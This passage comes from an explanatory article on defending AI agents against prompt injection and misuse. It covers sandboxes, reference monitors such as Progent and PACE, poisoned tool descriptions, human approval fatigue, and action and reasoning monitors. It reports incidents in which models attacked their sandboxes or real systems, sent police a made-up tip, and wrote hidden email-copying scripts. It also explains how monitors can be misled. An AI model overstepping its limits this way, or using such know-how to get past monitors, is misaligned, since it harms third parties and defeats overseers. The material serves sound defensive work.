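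Anthropic has since acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It moved its own high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and asked outside testers to follow new rules. Under these rules, the sandbox should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

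The rules also say that the prompt should contain an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" instead of a claim such as "You do not have internet access". The false claim had given the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the simulation. It does not fully explain their behaviour, since Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real and carried on anyway.

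These conditions were unusually risky because both companies had told models to break into computers and had removed some of their normal safeguards. In a later test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it is plausible that an ordinary coding assistant would attack its sandbox much less often.

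### What sandboxes cost

Virtual machines take longer to start than containers and use more memory, which adds up when a developer runs thousands of short tasks. Someone also has to install the tools each task needs, update the list of network destinations the agent may reach, and check the settings. Some of this work is hard to automate, because only a person who knows the task can judge whether the agent needs a particular website.

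A sandbox that is too strict also blocks legitimate work, which can create a security problem. In May, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored on Google Drive, but the network block unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent reasoned at length and then tried, unsuccessfully, to compromise the package server to get online. The task was office work, so this kind of behaviour is not confined to cybersecurity evaluations.

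To avoid this, Anthropic now tells testers to confirm that a task can be solved before they run it. Developers of ordinary agents can't check every user request this way, but they can at least make it easy for an agent to report that the sandbox has blocked something, and treat that report as an acceptable result.

### Access that someone gave the agent on purpose

A sandbox does not stop an agent from misusing access that its developer or user deliberately gave it. If the bill-paying assistant has permission to make payments, the sandbox allows a payment to a fraudster just as it allows one to the electricity company.

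The UK's AI Security Institute encountered this problem in tests that gave agents live internet access so they could download tools. The agents were allowed to attack only a simulated network, but nobody had told them explicitly how they could use the internet. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions while looking for a way into the simulation, and Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

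This kind of misuse does not require hacking. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real, unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police department's systems marked the tip as spam. Anthropic did not discover the incident until 28 September, and has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That works for tests, but not for a browsing assistant, which needs live access to websites.

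Email raises the same difficulty. If an agent has permission to send email, a sandbox that only checks which mail server it connects to would not stop it from secretly copying outgoing messages to an unauthorised recipient. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to do this, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company as suspecting, but not being certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection.

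## Permission limits and human approval

A sandbox treats a payment to a fraudster the same as a payment to the electricity company, so software has to examine the payment request itself to tell them apart. It can apply the principle of least privilege, under which an agent should hold only the permissions its current task needs. An assistant that has to pay one electricity bill needs to read emails and make one payment of a plausible size, but it doesn't need to forward emails, change the bank password or pay anyone else.

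### What a reference monitor has to do

Developers can enforce least privilege with a reference monitor, which is fixed code that checks every tool call. J. P. Anderson described the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. Narisetty and colleagues apply his three requirements to agents: the monitor must always run, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify.

A monitor that checks only the payment tool is not always invoked if the assistant can also open the bank's website in a browser and pay there. It is not tamper-proof if the policy sits in a file that the agent can edit. The last requirement, that people can verify the monitor, is easier to meet with a few dozen lines of ordinary code than with a language model, because nobody can read a model's weights and confirm what it will allow.

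Narisetty and colleagues also use the requirements to describe how defences fail. For example, a side channel means that the monitor is not always invoked. A system is harder to verify if a language model writes the policy, even if fixed code enforces it.

### A policy for the electricity bill

Suppose the user has asked the assistant to pay this month's electricity bill, and the company's account is already among the user's saved payees. A policy could limit the payee, the amount and the number of payments:

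```
payments_made = 0

for each tool call:
    if tool is search_inbox or read_email:
        allow
    else if tool is send_money
         and to == saved_payee("electricity company")
         and 0 < amount <= 150
         and payments_made == 0:
        payments_made = 1
        allow
    else:
        refuse
```

If the agent made the following calls in order, the monitor would respond like this:

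| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox for "electricity bill" | Allow | Reading is permitted |
| Pay £80 to the stranger's account | Refuse | Wrong payee |
| Pay £900 to the electricity company | Refuse | Above the limit |
| Pay £80 to the electricity company | Allow | Meets every condition |
| Pay £80 to the electricity company again | Refuse | One payment already made |
| Forward the bill to the stranger | Refuse | No rule allows it |

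The last refusal shows why the policy refuses by default. Nobody had to predict that an attacker would want to forward an email.

The monitor counts the payment before sending it. If it handles one call at a time, two requests that arrive together cannot both pass. However, a payment the bank rejects still uses up the allowance, so the user has to authorise another attempt.

A fake bill could still make the assistant pay the electricity company £150 instead of £80. But the money would go to a company the user deals with, and the fixed limit on payments would also limit the loss. The same limit would block a genuine winter bill of £180.

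Limits on payee and amount also do little to control what a payment is for. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The policy may permit the supplier and the amount, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which was not part of the agent's task. A tighter policy could require every payment to match an invoice that someone had already approved.

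### How Progent writes and changes its rules

Writing a policy by hand for each request would often take longer than doing the task itself. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy and fixed code enforces it.

Each Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, under conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare a number with a limit, look for a value in a list, or match a pattern in text. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it normally tells the agent why, so the agent can try another way to do the task. The conditions cover only the current call, so the one-payment limit in the bill example would need a counter outside the rules.

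The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any emails or web pages. But some tasks cannot be fully planned in advance. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs tools that the first policy doesn't allow.

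Progent lets the model propose a new policy after a tool call. The model first decides whether the call could justify a change, without seeing the result. If so, it reads the result and writes a proposal. The result may contain an injection, so fixed code checks the proposal. If A(P) is the set of all calls that a policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

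which means that it allows nothing the old policy refused. Progent tests this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P refuses. If it finds one, the proposal is an expansion and needs approval.

In the example, adding the Slack tool is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, restricting posts to that name is a narrowing and needs no approval. If a planted instruction then leads the model to propose permission to email a stranger, the solver detects another expansion. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates were expansions.

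This guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but not that they narrow to the right values. Suppose the first policy in the bill example allowed a payment of up to £150 to any account, because the user had not given an account number. After reading the fake bill, the model might change the policy to allow payments only to the stranger's account. This change would take effect automatically because it narrows the permissions.

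Developers can build Progent into an agent or run it as a proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy requires no changes to the agent, but it cannot check calls to built-in tools that bypass it. Organisations can also set permanent rules that take priority over the rules the model writes for a task.

### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and to write the policies. In the current version of their paper, attacks on AgentDojo succeed 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another benchmark of injection attacks on agents, the success rate falls from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same.

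In these tests, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Permissions could therefore grow whenever the model proposed it, which makes the results more impressive in one way but means they don't test the guarantee. They mainly show that GPT-4o writes good policies, since the first policy, without updates, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was zero, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never, for example, allow payments to just anyone.

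Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Rules written by someone who knew which tools to trust stopped those attacks too. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade an agent to prefer a different, legitimate hotel. Progent is not designed to stop attacks that use only the permissions the task requires.

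In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an independent test of Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that served as both the agent and the policy writer. They ran eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, pairing each task with every injection task in its suite, and repeated the test three times. Their adaptive attack used a single template that presented the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step, in the hope that the policy writer would allow it.

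| Suite | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

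The fall in the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% supports the original finding. The adaptive attack's 2.6% success rate is much weaker evidence that Progent resists attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the softer wording meant to fool the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey, so the rate may be low because the attack was poor. On banking tasks, the adaptive attack succeeded slightly more often than the fixed one. The three runs gave similar results, but all used the same tasks and the same weak model, so they do not show what would happen with other tasks, a stronger model or an optimised attack.

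No attack succeeded in the workspace suite even without a defence, so its results can't show whether Progent improves security. Progent halved the share of tasks completed there, and the protected agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues found no comparable loss of utility with GPT-4o, so much of the loss is probably due to a weak policy writer. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this general kind, and their paper has not been peer reviewed.

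### Tying permissions to where data came from

Progent checks the value of an argument but not its source, so it can't distinguish an account number the user typed from one a stranger emailed. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on where data came from, as CaMeL and FIDES do, but places it in a monitor that runs just before each tool call.

PACE uses fixed code to turn the user's request into a set of permissions, which can limit purpose, arguments, budget and duration. It takes these only from the user's own channel, so nothing the agent reads or writes can extend them. PACE also records every value that enters or leaves a tool. For example, when the agent requests a payment, PACE looks up the account number in this record. If the number came from an email, which is untrusted content, PACE can block the payment. PACE can fail to trace a value that the model has reworded or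 reassembled.

The system that Li and colleagues tested is less strict than the one their proofs cover. If the check on sources blocks a call but the check on permissions accepts it, the tested version can still allow the call. So the guarantee about paths from untrusted data does not cover all of its decisions.

An experiment with the checks switched on and off suggests why Li and colleagues relaxed the source check. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time with no checks and never with either check alone. But the agent completed 76.8% of its tasks with no checks, 64.6% with the permission check alone, and only 13.6% with the source check alone. The full system completed 67.2%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it showed no security benefit over simpler versions. Cases like the fake bill are still a good reason to track sources, but these results add little further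 support.

On the full AgentDojo benchmark, the tested version of PACE still reduced the success rate of the most successful type of attack from 48–100% across three undefended models to 0–8.1%, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as before. In a smaller test with an automated adaptive attacker, attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without a defence and in none with PACE, although with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 11%. All 30 attacks aimed at actions outside the user's permissions, which should be the easiest kind for PACE to recognise. The researchers prepared policies and descriptions of each tool's effects for every benchmark, and a company using PACE would have to do similar work for its own tools.

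### Harmful instructions in tool descriptions

An agent also reads the descriptions of its tools. Many agents load tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. An MCP server supplies each tool's name, arguments and a description of when to use it, and the agent's software puts this text into the model's context. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a malicious server can use these descriptions to hide instructions that lead an agent to leak private data.

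A malicious tool can cause harm without ever running. For example, a weather tool's description could contain an instruction to include the user's address book in every email the model sends, and the model would then leak the address book through the email tool.

Reviewing a tool's code before installing it may not reveal a malicious instruction in its description. Li and colleagues describe two email tools with identical code. One tool's description contains an instruction for the model to write the message from a fixed template, while the other's contains an instruction to copy in a password from the context. A reviewer who also reads the descriptions has a better chance of catching the attack, but if the reviewer is a language model, the attacker's text can influence the review too.

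The same problem may affect Progent, because the model that writes its first policy reads the list of tools. Li and colleagues tested both systems on MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, and reported these results for the most successful type of attack:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, PACE | Refusals, no defence | Refusals, Progent | Refusals, PACE |
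|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 33% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 46% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 20% | 3% | 0% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87% | 46% | 3% | 28% | 78% | 29% |

The comparison is a little unfair to Progent, whose threat model assumes that attackers control the data an agent reads but not its tools. Developers who install tools from strangers cannot make that assumption, so they need a policy that comes from the user's request or from a person and does not rely on the tool descriptions.

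A tool can also change after someone has approved it. OpenAI points out that an update can let a read-only connection write data or send it somewhere new. It advises companies to keep a list of approved tools, with an owner and an expected effect for each, and to block new functions until the owner has reviewed them. A company could apply the same rule to changes in a tool's description, since one new sentence can alter an agent's behaviour as much as new code.

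### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

When an agent logs in to a bank account with its user's password, the bank cannot tell which of them made a payment, and the agent can do everything the user can. OpenAI recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person it works for. The records can then show who requested a task, which agent did it and what changed.

The agent's software can exchange this identity for a credential that covers one task. For the electricity bill, the bank might issue a token that permits one payment of up to £150 to the saved account and expires after ten minutes. The bank would enforce these limits, so they would hold even if the agent found a way round the monitor on its payment tool. A thief who copied the token could do little with it. Few banks offer tokens this narrow, so many agents will have broader access than they need.

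Stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. An access token may remain valid after the task that used it has ended, and revoking the token does not stop work already under way. A company that discovers a compromised agent has to stop the agent, revoke its access, and then check whether any of its work is continuing elsewhere.

### The Rule of Two

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. An agent that can read private files but has no way to send anything cannot leak them. If it can also email strangers, a prompt injection can make it email those files to an attacker.

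Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a simple test. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrusted content.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The rule is meant to prevent the worst effects of prompt injection while nobody can reliably detect it. Meta gives the example of an attacker who wants to steal the contents of an inbox through an email assistant. Developers could remove A by letting the assistant read only emails from trusted senders, remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data, or restrict C by requiring a person to check each message to a new recipient.

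The bill-paying assistant has all three properties, because it reads emails from strangers, has access to a bank account and makes payments. Under Meta's rule it needs supervision, such as the user's approval for each payment. Restricting payments to saved payees would also limit the third property.

An agent can change its properties during a session. For example, it might browse the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening private files. Meta also allows an agent to start a new session with an empty context, but this helps only if the new session does not load memories from the old one.

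The rule is easy to apply when designing a product, but it treats all private data alike, and an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. The agent that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police needed only to read web pages and submit a form. Nobody had attacked that agent, and Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

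### What to ask the user, and when

Progent, PACE and the Rule of Two can all refer difficult decisions to a person. The person's approval then acts as a permission, and it needs limits like any other. If a user approves an £80 payment to the electricity company, the software should allow that payment once, within a short time. If the agent changes the amount or the account, it should have to ask again.

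OpenAI advises showing reviewers what the proposed action would do, what it would affect and where any data would go, because they learn very little from the name of a familiar service. A request such as "Allow the assistant to use your bank?" gives the user almost nothing to check. A useful request for the fake bill might read: "Pay £80 to an account you have never paid before. The account number comes from an email that arrived today. Your last electricity payment went to a different account." Ordinary software should fill in these facts from its records, since a model that has read an injection might describe the payment misleadingly.

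OpenAI suggests requiring approval or another independent check for actions such as sending money, changing records and contacting customers. Searching an inbox for a bill does not need such a check. Read access can still matter, because even if outgoing messages require approval, an agent with access to sensitive records may be able to disclose them some other way.

### How often people approve without checking

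Meta warned in 2025 that an agent that follows its rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning blindly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to them. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's figures at the time showed that users approved 93% of requests.

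By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these commands are probably safe and deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that people approve carelessly. The ways users avoid the requests are more revealing. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or selected "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Many users had also written rules that approve any Python program in advance, which in practice allows almost anything.

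Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

People may be more careful with their own files than with a test project they are paid to finish, so the true rate could be higher. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic used the study to promote a product that replaces most of these requests, and the study has not been independently repeated. Still, the decline over a session fits approval fatigue, and human approval would not be a reliable safeguard even if the true rate were a few percentage points above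 13.6%.

These figures matter for any defence that relies on human approval. Progent's attack success rate was zero assuming a vigilant reviewer, and 1.0% when every permission expansion was approved. The higher rate is probably a better guide to what would happen with a tired reviewer.

Claude Code users are much more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those they see. Many of these rejections may be unrelated to safety, but they suggest that users read the plans. A developer could therefore ask the user to approve one plan with clear limits, enforce those limits with a reference monitor, and ask again only when the agent needs to exceed them.

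Anthropic chose instead to have a model judge each action, and reports that the model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's high-stakes changes to production systems.

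## Monitoring an agent's actions

The model that replaced most of Claude Code's permission requests is a behaviour monitor, a model or program that watches what an agent does and judges whether it is acceptable. Fixed rules can refuse a £900 payment, but they cannot determine whether an £80 payment makes sense. A behaviour monitor can try to judge that, although it will sometimes be wrong.

Many of the actions such a monitor has to stop are honest mistakes. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. A rule that allowed the agent to cancel jobs would have permitted this deletion.

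### Before the action or afterwards

A check before an action can block it, but the agent has to wait for the answer. A review afterwards can take longer and cover the whole session, but it can only limit or repair the harm. OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents after they finish. According to IT Brief Australia, a model reads their tool use and reasoning within 30 minutes of the end of a session and sends suspicious cases to people. That may be soon enough to cancel a leaked access key but too late to stop a bank payment.

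Checking actions in advance makes sense when they are hard to undo. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the user's project without a check by the monitor, because version control keeps the earlier copies. The monitor checks most shell commands and web requests before they run. Google's Policy Guardian, which checks Gemini's commands, uses fixed rules to pass routine commands quickly and a model to assess the ambiguous or riskier ones.

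An agent can continue its task after a monitor blocks an action. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way. An agent with unlimited attempts might eventually get a bad action approved, so the software stops it after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to the equivalent monitor in the coding agent Codex, describes a limit of three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

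### What a monitor can read

Each kind of information helps a monitor answer a different question. In the bill-paying example, it could use the following:

| Information | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The kind of action | A payment |
| Arguments | What the action affects | £80 to a particular account |
| User's request | What the user wanted | To pay the electricity bill |
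| Earlier tool calls | How the agent got there | It opened two emails first |
| Tool results | Where a value came from | The account number was in the stranger's email |
| Agent's stated reasoning | Why the agent says it is acting | It believes the company has changed banks |

Giving a monitor more information can make it less accurate. Anthropic's monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results, the monitor did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to influence the monitor. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

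### Does the action serve the request?

A monitor can check whether an action is harmful, or whether it helps with what the user requested. The second check is useful against prompt injection because an injected action may look harmless by itself. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) built an early monitor based on the second check in *The Task Shield*.

Task Shield uses a language model to extract every instruction from the user's messages, which gives a list of goals t₁, t₂ and so on. It then extracts the instructions in each tool result and in the agent's own plans, and treats each tool call as an instruction too. For each instruction e, the model gives a score c(e, tⱼ) between 0 and 1 for how much e contributes to goal tⱼ. The total is

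C(e) = Σⱼ c(e, tⱼ)

and Task Shield flags e if the total is zero. Looking up which meeting rooms are free scores highly when the user wants to book one, even though it books nothing. If the user asks for an email to Alice and the agent addresses it to Bob, the call should score zero. Task Shield then blocks the call, reminds the agent of the user's goals and lets it try again.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the monitor, Task Shield reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest fixed attack from 47.69% to 2.07%. Under attack, the agent completed 69.79% of its users' tasks, up from 50.08%. Jia and colleagues ran each test once and did not try adaptive attacks. They acknowledge that Task Shield is susceptible to such attacks because it relies on a language model for both extraction and scoring.

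Paying the fake bill would probably score well because it appears to serve the user's goal of paying the electricity bill. The check is also hard to apply when the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, since the goals come from the list.

Even without an attacker, a monitor can misjudge how much a request permits. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

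### How AttriGuard looks for the cause of an action

An attacker can also invent a reason why a harmful action is necessary. A planted email might claim that the electricity company needs the user's bank statements before it can accept a payment, and a monitor that checks only whether forwarding them would help with the bill could approve the action. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks what caused the agent to propose the action. If the user's task caused it, the agent should still propose the action when the emails can no longer persuade or command the agent.

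AttriGuard, released in March 2026, tests this before each tool call:

1. The agent proposes a call, and the software holds it back.
2. Another model rewrites the tool results that the agent has read. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and commands into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
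3. The software runs the agent's model again with the rewritten results. It keeps the agent's earlier actions exactly as they were, because otherwise the two runs could drift apart for unrelated reasons.
4. The software compares the calls. If the second run doesn't use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If the tool and arguments match, the call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, a model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.

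For a call c, the quantity that AttriGuard tries to detect is

log p(c) − log p₀(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and p₀(c) is the probability after reading a version with no power to steer it. Suppose the agent would forward the bank statements with probability 90% after reading the planted email and 1% after reading a neutral report of it. The difference is log 90, or about 4.5. For a search of the inbox, with probabilities of 90% and 85%, it is about 0.06. Commercial models do not normally reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a single second run as a rough test.

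An agent that always works from the rewritten text can miss details lost in the rewriting. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini without attacks, such an agent completed 61.76% of its tasks, compared with 70.59% for AttriGuard, which uses the rewritten text only for checking.

### AttriGuard against adaptive attacks

None of the four fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Then He and colleagues adapted the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*. They gave it a description of the defence and, after each attempt, a list of the calls the defence had blocked. They ran up to 200 queries on each of 61 randomly chosen cases, with AttriGuard on its stricter setting, and repeated the Gemini tests with up to 500 queries per case.

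| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 queries | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 500 queries | Llama 3.3 70B, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 81.97% | 90.16% | – |
| PIGuard | 52.46% | 57.38% | 55.74% |
| PromptArmor | 29.51% | 31.15% | 40.98% |
| MetaSecAlign | – | – | 24.59% |
| AttriGuard | 6.56% | 6.56% | 9.84% |

The rates for AttriGuard come from four and six successful attacks in 61 cases, so the true rates could be as high as about 16% and 20%. AttriGuard's developers also ran the attack themselves, without human testers, who had beaten every challenge in the contest Nasr and colleagues organised. But the same search succeeded much more often against the other defences, including PromptArmor, which had earlier limited a weaker adaptive attack to a 0.34% success rate. More than doubling the number of queries made no difference against AttriGuard. Some of the attack texts were designed to stop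 the rewriting model from changing them, but none did.

AttriGuard increased the average time per task from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama and doubled the amount of text the agent's model had to process. CaMeL took 105 seconds in the same comparison. AttriGuard also blocked more legitimate calls on long tasks. On travel tasks, some of which need up to 18 tool calls, Llama's completion rate fell by roughly 20%. He et al. suggest asking the user about a flagged call instead of blocking it, which would help only if the user paid attention.

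### When the attacker's goal fits the task

All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The search had removed everything that sounded like a command, leaving little more than a remark that the site had further information. An agent looking for information might reasonably follow that up, so the agent still proposed the same visit after reading the rewritten text.

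He and colleagues say that AttriGuard attributed these calls correctly, because visiting the site could plausibly serve the user's task. That is a fair defence of the method, but the attacks still succeeded. The 6.56% rate therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, and it could have been much higher if more of AgentDojo's attacks had goals that resembled part of the user's task.

AttriGuard explicitly excludes cases where the user lets untrusted content, such as a to-do list that a stranger can edit, decide the action or argument that the attacker wants to control. The evaluation omits 62 of the benchmark's 944 pairs, which are either these cases or attacks that change only the agent's text.

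The fake bill seems to belong to the same category. After rewriting, the email would still state that £80 was payable to the stranger's account, and the agent would probably still pay it. AttriGuard should be good at stopping an email that diverts the agent to a different task, but it cannot check whether a bill is genuine.

### Why most alerts can be false

As with injection detectors, most of a monitor's alerts can be false because the events it looks for are rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, or about 105 false alerts for each true one.

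In general, if a share p of actions is harmful, and the monitor catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

which is about 0.9% here.

If the monitor blocks every action it flags, a task with 50 harmless actions has about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming the errors are independent. Users could tolerate this if the agent usually found another way to finish the task, but not if each block ended it. If people instead spend two minutes reviewing each alert, they would need about 336 hours to find 95 harmful actions. They might also stop reading carefully, as people do with permission requests.

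Raising the threshold would not easily solve this. To catch 95% of harmful actions with one false alarm per real alert, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless action in 10,500.

Anthropic reduces the problem with a fast first stage that flags anything doubtful and a slower second stage that reasons about the flagged actions. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls and misses on 52 real actions that had gone too far. The table applies those rates to the hypothetical million actions.

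| Monitor | Harmful actions caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alerts for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95 | 9,999 | 106 |
| Anthropic, first stage only | 93 | about 85,000 | 911 |
| Anthropic, both stages | 83 | about 4,000 | 49 |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but raises the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. These miss rates are rough estimates because they are based on only 52 cases. Anthropic describes the result as clearly better for people who had turned off all checks, and arguably worse for people who review every action carefully.

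A developer can also skip monitoring for actions that are unlikely to do harm. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's monitor checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the monitor refused seven. If the one harmful action in 10,000 were always among those 720, about one in nine alerts from the monitor in the invented example would be real, instead of one in 106. This approach would miss any harm done inside the sandbox, so it works only if the sandbox is strict.

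The share of harmful actions can also rise suddenly. If an attacker raised it to one in 100, about half of the same monitor's alerts would be real. A threshold that produces too many false alarms in normal use could therefore be reasonable during an attack.

### How the text can mislead the monitor

A language model used as a monitor can mistake data for instructions, just as the agent can. If it reads the stranger's email to decide whether a payment is legitimate, the email can influence that decision. The agent's explanations can also mislead the monitor, for example if the agent falsely claims that the user already approved the payment.

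Anthropic removes both from what its monitor reads. Google uses a similar design in the Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic" that receives only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. An attacker can't use a malicious page to address the Critic directly, but might still reach such a monitor through the action itself, for instance if the agent copies text from the page into a message.

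The disadvantage is that the monitor has less evidence. Anthropic's monitor can't distinguish a job identification number that an agent found in a search result from one it made up. In the bill example, a monitor that never read the emails could not check whether the account number matched the one on the real bill.

OpenAI's monitor for Codex, by contrast, reads relevant tool results and the agent's visible updates, and it can look up missing information. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, it refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate was 90.2% when the tests also included deleting and tampering with data, though OpenAI considered many of the additional misses minor. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers found ways to mislead the monitor into approving commands.

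Trajectory Labs compared the two products in July 2026, in a test that Anthropic commissioned. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's monitor and 19.03% with full access. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with Anthropic's monitor, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the result is almost no evidence of how well the monitor works. The models differed as well as the monitors, and OpenAI has since updated its monitor. The results therefore don't show which choice of text is better.

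Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by having ordinary software give the monitor specific facts. Anthropic's monitor now receives information on whether an upload's destination is public or private, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic made changes of this kind after Apollo Research attacked the monitor with synthetic examples, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In the bill example, software could report that the user had never paid this account before, without showing the monitor any of the email.

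### How far to trust stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search this reasoning for signs of a harmful plan that the action alone would not reveal. OpenAI's post-session reviews include the reasoning, but its monitor for individual actions does not receive it.

In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI described monitoring a model's reasoning as a complement to checks on its actions. Anthropic points out that checks on actions can catch a model that conceals its reasoning if its action breaks a rule, while reasoning can expose a model whose actions look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on their monitor when a model strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning as well, but do not claim that this would always reveal its intentions.

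That caution is justified because an agent that has followed an injection may invent a justification, and training can teach a model to conceal reasoning that would be penalised. Even honest reasoning may not predict the action, since some models trained with RETA correctly identified an instruction as untrusted and then followed it anyway. A stated plan to steal money is a strong reason to stop an agent, but a harmless explanation is only weak evidence that its next action is safe. The software still needs to check the payee even if the assistant reasons that the stranger's account belongs to the electricity company.

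## How defences combine, what they cost and how to test them

Because each of these defences sometimes fails, companies use several together.

### Google's layers for Gemini

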